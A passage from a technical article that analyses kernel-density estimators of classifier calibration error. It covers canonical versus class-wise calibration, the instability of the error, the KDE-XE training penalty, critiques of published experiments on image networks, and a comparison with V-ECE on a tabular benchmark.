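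A wider kernel would include more labels but increase smoothing bias, and the best bandwidth depends on the unknown smoothness of the density. *Minimax properties* outlines a procedure that selects the bandwidth from the data and still achieves the best rate for squared loss, but only for up to four classes. With four classes, the smoothness index $\beta$ must lie between 1.5 and 2, which excludes densities that are only Lipschitz ($\beta = 1$).

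### When predictions cluster near edges and corners

These worst-case figures may be too pessimistic for real classifiers. They are for predictions that fill the whole simplex, but a network that is uncertain about an image often divides nearly all the probability between two or three classes. Such predictions lie near low-dimensional faces of the simplex, such as the edge between "cat" and "dog" or the triangle formed by "cat", "dog" and "deer".

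Suppose that every prediction of a ten-class model lies exactly on one of the 45 lines between two classes, and that 10,000 predictions are spread evenly over these lines, about 222 on each. At the midpoint of a line, the query-centred kernel gives no weight to predictions on other lines and treats those on the same line as a two-class Beta kernel would. With $h = 0.01$, $\hat R$ at the midpoint is about as noisy as an average of 39 labels, compared with an average of two labels when the predictions fill the simplex. The error also falls with sample size at the same rate as in a two-class problem, so a tenfold cut in the mean squared error would take 18 times as much data instead of 1,800 times.

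Real predictions lie near the faces but not on them, and there is only indirect evidence that they are near enough. Popordanoska and colleagues plot a network's predictions for three classes of CIFAR-10, and most points lie along the edges of the triangle. The ResNet-50 mentioned earlier gave its predicted class a probability of at least 0.9 for nearly 92% of the ten-class images. Neither finding shows how many labels lie near the remaining, uncertain predictions, which contribute most of the noise in the squared error. The theorems of Ouimet and Tolosana-Delgado do not settle the question either, because they assume a bounded density.

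One can measure the problem on a given test set by computing $1/S$, the effective number of labels, from the weights at each prediction. If this number is below about ten for many of the uncertain predictions, the canonical estimate at those predictions is mostly noise, whatever the number of classes.

### The synthetic test with four and eight classes

The main evidence that the kernel estimator works for canonical calibration with more than three classes comes from a simulation by Popordanoska and colleagues. They drew probability vectors uniformly, sharpened them with a temperature of 0.6, and drew labels from the sharpened vectors. They then sharpened the vectors again at the same temperature to produce overconfident predictions, and computed the true calibration error by numerical integration.

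One experiment compared the kernel estimator with a binned estimator on the simplex, for four and eight classes and up to 20,000 examples. The kernel's bandwidth was chosen using leave-one-out likelihood. The binned estimator was run with several common choices for the number of bins per class, including Doane's formula, a standard rule for histograms. The kernel estimate converged to the true value for both numbers of classes, while the binned estimates were still poor with 20,000 examples.

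The bins unsurprisingly fail with eight classes and ten bins per class, because 11,440 boxes meet the simplex and each contains fewer than two examples on average. In a separate three-class comparison on CIFAR-10, the two estimators gave comparable results.

The kernel's success is more informative, but the test made its task easier by giving it a large true error to measure. Noise matters much less in that case than when a classifier is nearly calibrated. In a typical draw with eight classes, the largest probability is about 0.34. The first sharpening raises it to about 0.49, which becomes the true frequency, and the second raises it to about 0.69, which becomes the prediction. The $L_1$ gap, summed over all eight classes, is about 0.4. The test was also harder than real data in one way, because predictions with a largest probability of 0.69 are more spread out than those of a confident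 network.

In later simulations by Zhou and colleagues, some with milder miscalibration, the likelihood-tuned kernel had substantial errors with both four and eight classes. They attribute the kernel's difficulty with many classes to sparse data on the simplex. The 2022 result therefore shows that the estimator can detect severe miscalibration with eight classes, but not that likelihood tuning is generally accurate with that many classes.

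### An unstable target

More data cannot solve every problem, because the calibration error can change abruptly when the predictions barely change. Chidambaram and colleagues give an example with two classes and two equally common kinds of input. One kind always has label 1 and the other always has label 0. A classifier predicts 0.51 for the first kind and 0.49 for the second.

If a binary classifier predicts a probability of 0.51 for every input in class 1 and 0.49 for every other input, the true frequency of class 1 is 1 among the first group and 0 among the second. Both gaps are 0.49, so the $L_1$ calibration error is 0.49, counting only the gap for class 1. If the two classes are equally common, changing every prediction by 0.01 to 0.50 reduces the error to zero, because the true frequency is then also 0.50. If the original predictions differ from 0.50 by only one millionth, the error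 is almost exactly 0.5, and changing them to 0.50 still reduces it to zero.

Such jumps are possible for almost any calibrated classifier. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that the $L_1$ error is continuous at a classifier only if the error equals the average gap between the prediction and the true probability given the input. A calibrated classifier has an error of zero, so it meets this condition only if its probabilities are right for every input. In the earlier medical example, a model gave a cancer risk of 0.6 to two equally large groups with true risks of 1 and 0.2. Predicting 0.601 for the first group and 0.599 for the second would separate the groups and raise the calibration error from zero to about 0.4.

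The jump does not require tied predictions. In another of their examples, a calibrated model's predictions are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Arbitrarily small changes that depend on a second feature of the input are enough to reveal each label, and the error jumps from zero to one third. (Their proof gives one half, but the integrals in it add up to one third.)

A kernel estimate changes gradually between the two answers as the bandwidth grows. For the predictions 0.49 and 0.51, a query-centred Beta kernel gives each example at the other prediction a relative weight of $\exp(-0.0008/h)$. With a large sample, the results are:

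| Bandwidth $h$ | Weight of the other prediction | $\hat R$ at 0.51 | Reported $L_1$ error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 1.000 | 0.490 |
| 0.0003 | 0.07 | 0.935 | 0.425 |
| 0.001 | 0.45 | 0.690 | 0.180 |
| 0.003 | 0.77 | 0.566 | 0.056 |
| 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.520 | 0.010 |
| 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.510 | 0.000 |

The estimate begins to fall when the kernel's width, about $\sqrt h/2$ here, approaches the gap of 0.02 between the predictions. Commonly used bandwidths, from 0.0001 to 0.01, give estimates that cover almost the whole range from 0.49 to zero.

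The example breaks the assumption that the predictions have a density, because they take only two values. Spreading each value into a narrow, smooth peak would make the density Lipschitz, so the consistency result would apply. The table would hardly change, however, because $R$ would still rise from 0 to 1 over a distance of about 0.02. For any fixed peaks, the estimate converges to the true error once $h$ is small enough and $n$ large enough. But one can always move the peaks closer together, so no sample size is sufficient for every Lipschitz density.

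Binned estimates are even less stable here. Chidambaram and colleagues drew 1,000 examples from a version of this problem with predictions about 0.0001 from 0.5. As they increased the number of bins from 1 to 100, the binned estimate alternated between about 0 and about 0.5, depending on whether a bin edge fell at 0.5. Their logit-smoothed estimate stayed near zero, except with very wide noise. It is stable because it measures a different quantity. The noise was always much wider than the gap between the two scores, so it merged the predictions.

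They found no sign of this problem in real image classifiers. For networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the binned and logit-smoothed top-label errors were nearly identical over a wide range of bin numbers and noise widths. On the CIFAR data, these settings also did not change which network ranked as best calibrated. This is reassuring for top-label calibration at the resolutions they tried, but both methods could have missed finer variation in $R$, and the experiments did not test canonical calibration.

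A kernel estimate is therefore best understood as the calibration error at a stated resolution. If users of the classifier would treat predictions of 0.49 and 0.51 the same, the smoothed value near zero may be more useful than the unsmoothed one. The same reasoning motivates measures based on the distance to the nearest calibrated classifier.

### When class-wise estimates are sounder

Class-wise calibration replaces one estimation problem on a $(K-1)$-dimensional simplex with $K$ estimation problems on an interval. For each class, the mean squared error of $\hat R$ can shrink like $n^{-4/5}$, however many classes there are. Popordanoska, Gruber and colleagues used class-wise error in all their experiments, and on synthetic data their estimates were reliable regardless of the number of classes. They describe canonical error as substantially harder to estimate as the number of classes grows.

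With two classes, canonical and class-wise calibration are equivalent. With three classes and several thousand examples, estimating canonical calibration error is usually feasible. From about five classes on, feasibility depends on how many classes have non-negligible probability in the uncertain predictions. With ten or more, class-wise error is the safer default unless the predictions are known to cluster on a few faces of the probability simplex.

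Class-wise errors are still hard to estimate for rare classes. If 10,000 test images cover 1,000 equally common classes, each class has only about ten positive labels, and summing the errors over classes also sums their small upward biases. The example above has only two classes, so class-wise errors are also subject to the same abrupt jumps as any other calibration error.

Class-wise measures also miss errors that cancel within each class, as in the six-row weather table in the first section. Clear evidence of class-wise miscalibration is also evidence of canonical miscalibration, but a class-wise error near zero does not rule out canonical miscalibration.

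Merging classes is a compromise when only some distinctions matter. The developers of the vehicle discussed earlier could add up the probabilities of all animal classes, and separately those of all remaining classes except "person". The resulting three-class predictions lie in a triangle, and measuring their canonical calibration tests whether the model divides its probability correctly between people and animals, which class-wise calibration does not fully check.

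## What the estimator has shown on neural networks

The kernel estimate is differentiable, so it can be included in a network's training loss. In 2022, Popordanoska and colleagues trained image classifiers this way and reported lower canonical calibration errors for most of them. But these calibration errors are close to twice the networks' classification error rates, so they are weak evidence about calibration. The top-label calibration errors, which the researchers measured with ordinary bins, are better evidence for the method.

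### Turning the estimate into a penalty

Gradient descent needs to know how the loss changes when a prediction moves slightly. Inside a bin, a small move doesn't change which labels the bin averages, so the average label has a gradient of zero, and at a bin edge it jumps. With a smooth kernel, every weight changes gradually. For two classes and a data-centred Beta kernel, the estimate at a prediction $f$ changes at the rate

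$$\frac{d\hat R}{df} = \sum_i v_i\,(y_i - \hat R)\,\frac{f_i - f}{h\,f(1-f)} ,$$

where $v_i$ are the neighbours' weights, rescaled to sum to one. This is roughly the slope of the labels against the predictions near $f$.

In the earlier example with four neighbours, the prediction was 0.80 and $\hat R$ was 0.60. If the kernel is bell-shaped, raising the prediction to 0.81 moves it away from the neighbour at 0.78, whose label is 0, so $\hat R$ rises to 0.64 and the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.17. Gradient descent on this gap alone would therefore raise a prediction that already looks too high. With only a few labels, the gradient can reflect noise in them.

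Popordanoska and colleagues start from a constrained problem, which is to minimise the average loss while keeping the calibration error below some bound. The standard way to solve such problems is to add the constraint to the loss with a weight $\lambda$. For a batch of $n$ training examples, their loss is

$$-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n \log f_{j,y_j} \;+\; \lambda\,\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n \lVert \hat R_{-j} - f_j\rVert_1 ,$$

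where $f_{j,y_j}$ is the probability given to the class that occurred. The first term is the log loss, which the machine-learning literature calls cross-entropy. They call the combination KDE-XE and found that values of $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 0.2 gave a good balance between accuracy and calibration.

The log loss already contains a calibration error, so the penalty changes the balance between calibration and refinement. They work this out for two classes with the Brier score and the squared calibration error. Since the Brier score is calibration error plus refinement,

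$$\text{Brier} + \lambda\cdot\text{calibration error} = (1+\lambda)\,\text{Brier} - \lambda\cdot\text{refinement} .$$

The refinement is $\mathbb{E}[R] - \mathbb{E}[R^2]$, counting class 1 only, and $\mathbb{E}[R]$ is the overall frequency of class 1, which training cannot change. Minimising the left side is therefore the same as minimising

$$\text{Brier} + \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}[R^2] .$$

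If two classifiers have the same Brier score, the one that separates the classes less sharply is better calibrated, so it receives a smaller penalty.

With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the penalty would make no difference, because predicting the true class probabilities for every input minimises the log loss and gives a calibration error of zero. The penalty can help only when the network would otherwise overfit, but it uses the training images, where overfitting is hard to see. If a network gives every training image a probability of 1 for its correct class, the penalty is zero, no matter how overconfident the network is on new images.

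### What one batch can reveal

The batches contained 64 or 128 images. If 92% of a ten-class network's top probabilities are at least 0.9, as for the ResNet-50 mentioned earlier, a batch of 128 has about 12 predictions near each corner of the simplex and about ten uncertain ones. These ten can fall between any of 45 pairs of classes, so most have no close neighbour.

At a corner, each image has about 11 neighbours. If the network predicts 0.99 there and the true frequency is 0.97, the gap to detect is 0.02, but the standard error of $\hat R$ is 0.05. Training averages the gradients of many batches (about 350 per pass through 45,000 images), which reduces random noise but not the bias of small-sample estimates.

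For the $L_1$ penalty, this bias can favour overconfidence. If the true frequency at a corner is 0.95 and $\hat R$ is the plain average of 11 labels, all 11 labels agree 57% of the time, so the median of $\hat R$ is 1. The average absolute gap is smallest at the median. For one class, this gap is 0.050 if the network predicts 1, but 0.057 if it correctly predicts 0.95. A squared penalty would avoid this, because the average squared gap is smallest at the mean. In practice, the log loss counteracts the bias, and on CIFAR-100 the penalised networks were less overconfident than the ordinary ones.

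Isolated predictions have almost no influence. As described earlier, Popordanoska's code gives them an $L_1$ gap of about 1, which stays the same when the prediction changes, so its gradient is zero. At a bandwidth of 0.001, the predictions (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) are already too far apart to count as neighbours.

The penalty adds little computation, because a batch of 128 needs only about 16,000 kernel weights. On CIFAR-10 it lengthened training by 1.3% to 3.5%, depending on the network. The slowest of the four networks took 154.9 seconds per pass through the data with the penalty and 152.9 without it.

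### The 2022 experiments

Popordanoska and colleagues used two medical data sets, where the whole probability vector matters for diagnosis, and CIFAR-10:

- Kather has 5,000 microscope images of colorectal cancer, showing eight classes of tissue. They trained on 4,000.
- DermaMNIST has 10,015 images of skin lesions in seven classes. They trained on 7,007.
- For CIFAR-10, they trained on 45,000 images.

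They trained four kinds of image network on each: ResNet-110, ResNet-110 with stochastic depth (SD), Wide-ResNet-28-10 and DenseNet-40. Stochastic depth skips random layers during training.

They compared their penalty with plain cross-entropy, cross-entropy plus MMCE, and focal loss. MMCE is a different kernel-based calibration penalty, which Kumar, Sarawagi and Jain (2018) introduced in *Trainable Calibration Measures for Neural Networks from Kernel Mean Embeddings*. Focal loss multiplies the log loss by a power of one minus the probability the model gives the correct class. With an exponent of 3, an image whose correct class has probability 0.9 has a thousandth of the loss it would have under cross-entropy.

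The table shows canonical $L_1$ errors on a scale from 0 to 2, before recalibration, and accuracies with plain cross-entropy and with the kernel penalty.

| Data and network | Cross-entropy | MMCE | Focal loss | Kernel penalty | Accuracy, cross-entropy | Accuracy, kernel penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kather, ResNet-110 | 0.335 | 0.343 | 0.325 | 0.311 | 0.840 | 0.860 |
| Kather, ResNet-110 SD | 0.329 | 0.235 | 0.209 | 0.198 | 0.870 | 0.914 |
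| Kather, Wide-ResNet | 0.177 | 0.201 | 0.270 | 0.162 | 0.933 | 0.921 |
| Kather, DenseNet-40 | 0.244 | 0.159 | 0.165 | 0.114 | 0.913 | 0.941 |
| DermaMNIST, ResNet-110 | 0.579 | 0.575 | 0.684 | 0.467 | 0.720 | 0.744 |
| DermaMNIST, ResNet-110 SD | 0.534 | 0.470 | 0.567 | 0.461 | 0.743 | 0.764 |
| DermaMNIST, Wide-ResNet | 0.546 | 0.470 | 0.623 | 0.455 | 0.736 | 0.754 |
| DermaMNIST, DenseNet-40 | 0.573 | 0.514 | 0.577 | 0.366 | 0.741 | 0.748 |
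| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.138 | 0.126 | 0.925 | 0.929 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 SD | 0.132 | 0.164 | 0.156 | 0.178 | 0.926 | 0.907 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet | 0.083 | 0.143 | 0.147 | 0.077 | 0.954 | 0.954 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-40 | 0.104 | 0.133 | 0.081 | 0.098 | 0.947 | 0.947 |

The kernel penalty gave the lowest error in ten of the twelve rows. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-110 SD, it gave the highest error of the four methods and reduced accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. On CIFAR-10 with DenseNet-40, focal loss gave a lower error. Accuracy was higher than with plain cross-entropy in eight rows, the same in two and lower in two.

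For DenseNet-40 on DermaMNIST, the paper's text gives a fall in calibration error from 66% to 45%, but its table gives a fall from 0.573 to 0.366. The figures in the text match a plot of accuracy against calibration error, where the errors seem to be generally higher than in the table. For example, the labelled scale of the CIFAR-10 plot starts at 0.150, but three of the table's four values for DenseNet-40 on CIFAR-10 are below 0.14.

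The paper does not explain the difference, but the bootstrap is a likely cause. The confidence intervals in the plots come from repeatedly drawing test images at random with replacement. In such a sample, about 63% of the entries have an exact copy elsewhere in the sample, and the copy brings an image's own label back into its estimate. This would raise the estimates if the plotted points are averages over these samples. The relative improvement is similar in the text (32%) and the table (36%).

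### Errors that follow accuracy

The same estimator served as both the penalty and the measure of success. If a flaw in the estimator let a network lower the estimate without becoming better calibrated, the lower estimate would still count as an improvement.

The reported calibration errors are also suspiciously close to twice the networks' error rates. For the four networks trained with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, the ratio of calibration error to twice the error rate is between 0.89 and 0.98. With ResNet-110, for example, the calibration error is 0.133 and twice the error rate is 0.150. On DermaMNIST, the ratio for cross-entropy networks is between 1.03 and 1.11.

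Two things could produce this pattern. One is a network that is always certain. Its canonical $L_1$ error is exactly twice its error rate, because each wrong prediction adds 1 to the gap for the predicted class and 1 to the gap for the correct class. The other is a bandwidth that is too small, which makes $\hat R$ the label of a single neighbour. When predictions are confident, their average distance from that label is also about twice the error rate.

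Overconfidence explains only part of the ResNet-110's reported canonical error of 0.133. If the network were always certain, its top-label error would equal its error rate of 0.075, but the binned estimate was 0.039. Its canonical error should therefore be at least about 0.078, because a gap for the predicted class implies an equal total gap for the other classes. The rest could be miscalibration that top-label error misses, or noise.

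If noise is a large part of these estimates, some of the apparent gains in calibration are gains in accuracy. For ResNet-110 SD on Kather, the reported calibration error fell by 0.131, while twice the error rate fell by 0.088. The failure on CIFAR-10 also fits this pattern, since the reported calibration error rose by 0.046 and twice the error rate rose by 0.038. The clearest exception is DenseNet-40 on DermaMNIST, where the reported calibration error fell by 0.207 although accuracy hardly changed.

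Popordanoska and colleagues also chose the bandwidths by leave-one-out likelihood, which often selects values that are too small. Berta and colleagues found overestimates with this method on tabular data, so the size of the bias may differ on these image networks.

The medical test sets were also small, since training left only 1,000 images for validation and testing on Kather and 3,008 on DermaMNIST. The rise in accuracy from 0.840 to 0.860 on Kather is therefore a difference of at most 20 images. The confidence intervals come from resampling the test images, so they don't measure how much the results would vary if the networks were trained again. For MMCE and the kernel penalty, the table gives results for the best of several values of $\lambda$, which favours both methods if the choice was based on the test images.

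### Temperature scaling and canonical error

Popordanoska and colleagues also applied temperature scaling to all 48 networks, fitting the temperature on validation images. They concluded that scaling does not improve canonical calibration, although it is known to improve top-label calibration. The reported canonical error rose for 37 networks, fell for ten and stayed the same for one. For the ResNet-110 trained with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, it rose from 0.133 to 0.170. After scaling, the kernel penalty had the lowest error in only six of the twelve rows.

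They note that Meelis Kull and colleagues found something similar in 2019, when temperature-scaled networks had good top-label calibration but much larger class-wise errors. This result is plausible because a single temperature cannot correct errors that differ between classes. That limitation explains why an error would remain, but not why it would grow in most cases.

A narrow kernel can make the estimate rise even when temperature scaling works perfectly. Suppose a two-class network predicts 0.99 for its chosen class, which is correct 90% of the time, and scaling lowers the prediction to 0.90. If $\hat R$ is just a neighbour's label, the results are:

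| | Before scaling | After scaling |
|---|---|---|
| True $L_1$ error | 0.18 | 0 |
| Reported $L_1$ error | 0.216 | 0.36 |

The reported error rises because the less confident prediction is further from the most common label. Scaling also spreads predictions out from the corners, which leaves them with fewer close neighbours and makes $\hat R$ noisier.

The log losses would be a better test, because when temperature scaling lowers the expected log loss, it lowers the canonical Kullback-Leibler error by the same amount. The $L_1$ error can rise while the Kullback-Leibler error falls, but this is unlikely in most cases. The 2022 results therefore do not show that temperature scaling fails to improve canonical calibration.

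### Evidence from ordinary bins

The best support for the penalty comes from a separate comparison on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which measured top-label error with 15 bins of equal size. This measure is independent of the kernel estimator. On CIFAR-100, adding the penalty to cross-entropy reduced the error as follows:

| Network | Cross-entropy | With kernel penalty |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 12.8% | 9.0% |
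| ResNet-110 SD | 11.2% | 7.8% |
| Wide-ResNet | 7.3% | 3.7% |
| DenseNet-40 | 9.2% | 8.0% |

The 95% confidence intervals, about one percentage point either way, do not overlap for the first three networks. On CIFAR-10, the error fell from 3.9% to 3.1% with ResNet-110 and from 3.6% to 2.8% with ResNet-110 SD, but those intervals overlap. Accuracy never changed by more than 0.8 percentage points.

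So the penalty can reduce top-label miscalibration on new images, even though each batch contains little information about $R$. The comparison does not include temperature scaling, which needs no retraining, so it doesn't show that the penalty is worth using when a validation set is available. Lower top-label calibration error also doesn't guarantee lower canonical calibration error.

### Choosing a recalibration method

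In 2024, Popordanoska, Gruber and colleagues used kernel estimates to test whether the best recalibration method depends on how one measures the error. They trained six image networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with five random seeds each, and recalibrated them with temperature scaling or isotonic regression. Temperature scaling minimises log loss, while isotonic regression passes each class's probability through a step function that never decreases, chosen to minimise squared error.

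They measured class-wise errors using the indirect estimate. They chose bandwidths by likelihood and a visual check of the density. The table shows half of their results, with values multiplied by 100.

| Data and network | KL, none | KL, isotonic | KL, temperature | Squared, none | Squared, isotonic | Squared, temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreResNet-164 | 1.58 | 1.20 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
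| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 2.85 | 1.36 | 1.38 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet | 1.21 | 1.09 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| CIFAR-100, PreResNet-20 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 1.23 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

The best method depended on the error measure. Temperature scaling gave the lower Kullback-Leibler error in 11 of the 12 combinations of network and data set, and isotonic regression gave the lower squared error in 11, with one tie. The two methods had practically equal Kullback-Leibler error for VGG16 on CIFAR-10, although the paper describes temperature scaling as much better on this measure for every network. On CIFAR-100, isotonic regression increased the Kullback-Leibler error of five of the six networks, by 12% to 26%.

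Each method thus did better on the error that corresponds to the loss it minimises. Isotonic regression probably did so badly on CIFAR-100 because of very small probabilities. If a class does not occur among the validation images with the lowest predictions, its fitted step function is zero there. If the true frequency is 0.001 and the program replaces the zero with 0.000001, the squared error is 0.000002, but the Kullback-Leibler error is 0.006. Such zeros are more common with 100 classes because each class has few examples.

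Isotonic regression can lose information by giving different predictions the same value, so a lower calibration error doesn't by itself make it the better choice. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by at most 0.1 percentage points, but accuracy depends only on the top class. The average Brier score or log loss on test data measures the combined effect on calibration and refinement, and doesn't require a kernel.

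Temperature scaling lowered both class-wise errors for all 12 combinations. This is another reason to doubt that temperature scaling usually makes calibration worse, although it does not directly contradict the 2022 result, which concerned canonical $L_1$ error.

### Other uses

Popordanoska, Tiulpin and Blaschko (2023) extended density-based estimation to object detectors in *Beyond Classification*. They argue that most calibration work has neglected detectors. A detector outputs boxes, each with a class and a probability. Because a box may cover an object only partly, one must define which boxes count as correct before estimating how often boxes are correct.

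Zhou and colleagues also applied the estimator to language models in their bandwidth study, but those models sorted reviews into a fixed set of classes and did not generate text.

Popordanoska, Gruber and colleagues also used $\hat R$ to estimate the sharpness of each layer of a network during training. They trained the network, which had four hidden layers of nine units each, to recognise handwritten digits. Sharpness here means how much the class frequencies vary with a layer's output. It cannot increase from one layer to the next, because each layer receives only the previous layer's output. To apply a Dirichlet kernel, they mapped each layer's output reversibly to a probability vector, which preserves its information about the class.

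Sharpness rose steeply in all layers at first. It then stopped rising in the first two layers and rose more slowly in the last two, and the difference between layers later shrank. However, nine units have as many dimensions as a ten-class problem, where $\hat R$ can depend on very few labels. Noise in $\hat R$ raises the estimated sharpness by an amount that can differ between layers, so small differences between the curves may not be real.

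## How the kernel estimator compares with other estimators

Lane lists 82 calibration metrics and groups those for classifiers by technique into point-based, bin-based, kernel or curve-based, and cumulative metrics. When choosing a method, the quantity it estimates matters more than its technique. Some alternatives to the Dirichlet-kernel estimator use a different technique to estimate the same average distance between $R$ and $f(x)$. Others also use kernels but estimate a different quantity, so their values can differ from the $L_p$ error even with unlimited data.

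### Measuring the gain from recalibration

Perfect recalibration removes the calibration error from a proper score's average loss and leaves only the refinement. The calibration error is therefore the largest reduction in average loss that applying any function to the predictions can achieve. V-ECE, the estimator of Berta and colleagues, fits a recalibration map $g$, which turns each prediction into a corrected probability vector, and measures how much $g$ lowers the loss on examples not used to fit it.

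For the Brier score, the average loss at a prediction $f$ is $\lVert f-R\rVert_2^2$ plus the refinement before recalibration, and $\lVert g(f)-R\rVert_2^2$ plus the same refinement afterwards. The difference is

$$\lVert f-R\rVert_2^2 - \lVert g(f)-R\rVert_2^2 .$$

On average, the estimate equals the true squared gap minus the squared error of the map. A poor map can only lower this average, so it is at most the true calibration error. A single estimate can still be too high by chance.

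The guarantee requires that $g(f_j)$ does not depend on the label $y_j$. V-ECE therefore splits the data into five parts, fits the map on four, measures the loss on the fifth, and repeats this for each part.

A plug-in estimator uses the same map $g$, but estimates miscalibration as the distance from $g(f)$ to $f$. This estimate can be too high or too low, as the bias formula of Zhou and colleagues shows.

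Suppose a two-class model predicts class 1 with probability 0.8 where the true frequency is 0.7. For that class alone, the squared gap is 0.01 and the absolute gap is 0.1. The table shows each method's average estimate for different fitted values.

| Fitted value $g$ | Squared, plug-in | Squared, V-ECE | Absolute, plug-in | Absolute, V-ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.0900 | −0.0300 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
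| 0.60 | 0.0400 | 0.0000 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.85 | 0.0025 | −0.0125 | 0.05 | −0.10 |

The last column is right whenever the fitted value lies on the correct side of the prediction. For the $L_1$ error, V-ECE averages

$$\sum_{k=1}^K \mathrm{sign}\big(g_k(f_j)-f_{jk}\big)\,\big(y_{jk}-f_{jk}\big)$$

over the held-out examples. The difference $y_{jk}-f_{jk}$ averages to $R_k-f_{jk}$, so a correct sign turns it into the absolute gap and a wrong sign into minus the absolute gap. The map only has to get the direction of the miscalibration right, and mistakes cost little where the gap is small.

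This formula can also measure absolute error, even though absolute error is not a proper score. For any single proper score, the divergence between $f$ and $R$ shrinks faster than the gap between them near almost every prediction, so it cannot equal an absolute distance. V-ECE uses a different proper score for each prediction, with a kink at that prediction. The same construction works for any convex distance, including one that is zero for gaps below a chosen tolerance. With two classes, it can also split the $L_1$ error into overconfidence and underconfidence.

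No estimator of the $L_1$ error is unbiased in every case. Suppose a model always predicts 0.5 and the true frequency is $\theta$. With $n$ labels, the expected value of any estimator is a polynomial in $\theta$, but the true error $|\theta-0.5|$ has a kink at 0.5, so it is not a polynomial. The squared error $(\theta-0.5)^2$ is a polynomial, which is why products of different labels can remove the bias from estimates of it, but not from estimates of the $L_1$ error.

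V-ECE's squared estimate and the indirect estimate of Popordanoska, Gruber and colleagues are easy to confuse because both start from the average loss, but noise biases them in opposite directions. Noise in $\hat R$ makes the indirect estimate too high. V-ECE subtracts the recalibrated forecast's loss on held-out labels, and noise makes that loss too large, so the resulting estimate is too low.

When $\hat R$ leaves out the example's own label, its noise raises the plug-in squared error and lowers the V-ECE version by the same amount. The average of the two is

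$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n \big\langle \hat R_{-j}-f_j,\; y_j-f_j\big\rangle .$$

For a calibrated model, this quantity is zero on average at any bandwidth. For a miscalibrated one, smoothing can still raise or lower it. It requires no extra computation, but Berta and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

### A benchmark with known calibration errors

To test estimators, Berta and colleagues needed realistic miscalibration with a known $R$. They used 22 two-class tabular data sets and 21 multiclass ones with 3 to 26 classes, with eight trained models for each data set. For every model, they used TabICLv2, a neural network for tabular data, to fit a map from predictions to class probabilities on a separate set of examples. They then treated this map as the true $R$ and drew new labels from it for the test predictions, three times per model.

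The true error can then be computed exactly. The multiclass models had a median $L_1$ error of 0.057. The test sets had 915 to 10,177 examples.

The comparison covered 17 estimators for two classes and five for several classes. One was the leave-one-out kernel estimator with a bandwidth chosen by likelihood. Another was a version of V-ECE that used the same $\hat R$ as its map, so the two differ only in the last step. The standard version of V-ECE instead applies temperature scaling and then corrects the result with gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees.

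The table shows each estimator's total absolute error as a percentage of the total true calibration error. An estimator that always returned zero would score 100%.

| Estimator | Two classes, $L_1$ | Two classes, squared | Several classes, $L_1$ | Several classes, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel, plug-in | 88% | 289% | 111% | 294% |
| Kernel inside V-ECE | 31% | 58% | 44% | 88% |
| Standard V-ECE | 22% | 25% | 26% | 44% |
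| 15 bins with equal counts | 28% | 38% | not tested | not tested |
| 15 equal-width bins, noise subtracted | not defined | 25% | not tested | not tested |

In three of the four columns, the plug-in kernel estimator did worse than always reporting zero. Its estimates were nearly always too high, both with two classes and with several. The median $L_1$ estimate was more than twice the true value, and the median squared estimate was seven to eight times the true value.

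Most of this error comes from the plug-in step. With several classes, replacing that step reduced the $L_1$ error from 111% to 44%, and then replacing the kernel with boosted trees reduced it to 26%.

But the kernel estimate itself was also poor. Inside V-ECE, it gave a squared error of zero in most tests, because the result was negative and V-ECE replaces negative results with zero. A negative result means that $\hat R$ had a higher Brier score than the prediction it was meant to correct.

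The kernel estimator might have done better with a better bandwidth. The benchmark chose bandwidths only by likelihood, not by Risk Alignment or unweighted cross-validation. Likelihood does have one advantage inside V-ECE, since it doesn't use the labels and the lower bound therefore still holds.

An estimator that overestimates every model's error can still rank the models correctly. With several classes, the rank correlation between estimated and true $L_1$ errors was 0.73 for the plug-in kernel, 0.82 for the kernel inside V-ECE and 0.89 for standard V-ECE. For squared error, the correlation was 0.41 for the plug-in kernel and 0.83 for standard V-ECE.

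V-ECE recovered a median of 70% of the multiclass $L_1$ error but only 34% of the squared error, because the squared version requires the value of $R$, not just which side it lies on. Replacing negative results with zero never makes an individual estimate worse, but it can raise the average above the true error when that error is close to zero. V-ECE is also slower than the kernel estimator, taking about 2.5 seconds per 1,000 multiclass examples on a laptop, compared with 0.04 seconds.

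These results come from the developers of V-ECE and cover only tabular data. TabICLv2's own errors may also have made the artificial $R$ rougher than a real one, and so harder for every method to recover. The numbers above come from the paper's detailed tables and differ slightly from those in its main text. For squared error with two classes, for example, the text says V-ECE significantly beats the bins with noise subtracted, but the table shows no significant difference.

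### Kernel ridge regression

Gruber and Bach also treat calibration as a regression problem, but they fit the gap instead of $R$. Their simpler estimator fits a smooth function $q$ on the simplex to predict the residual $f_i-y_i$ from $f_i$. The residuals at a prediction $u$ average to the gap $u-R(u)$, so the squared length of $q(u)$ estimates the squared gap at $u$.

Kernel ridge regression chooses $q$ by minimising the squared prediction error plus a penalty $\lambda$ on roughness. Let $A$ be the $n\times n$ matrix of kernel values between the predictions, $a(u)$ the vector of kernel values between $u$ and each of them, and $D$ the matrix whose columns are the residuals. The solution is

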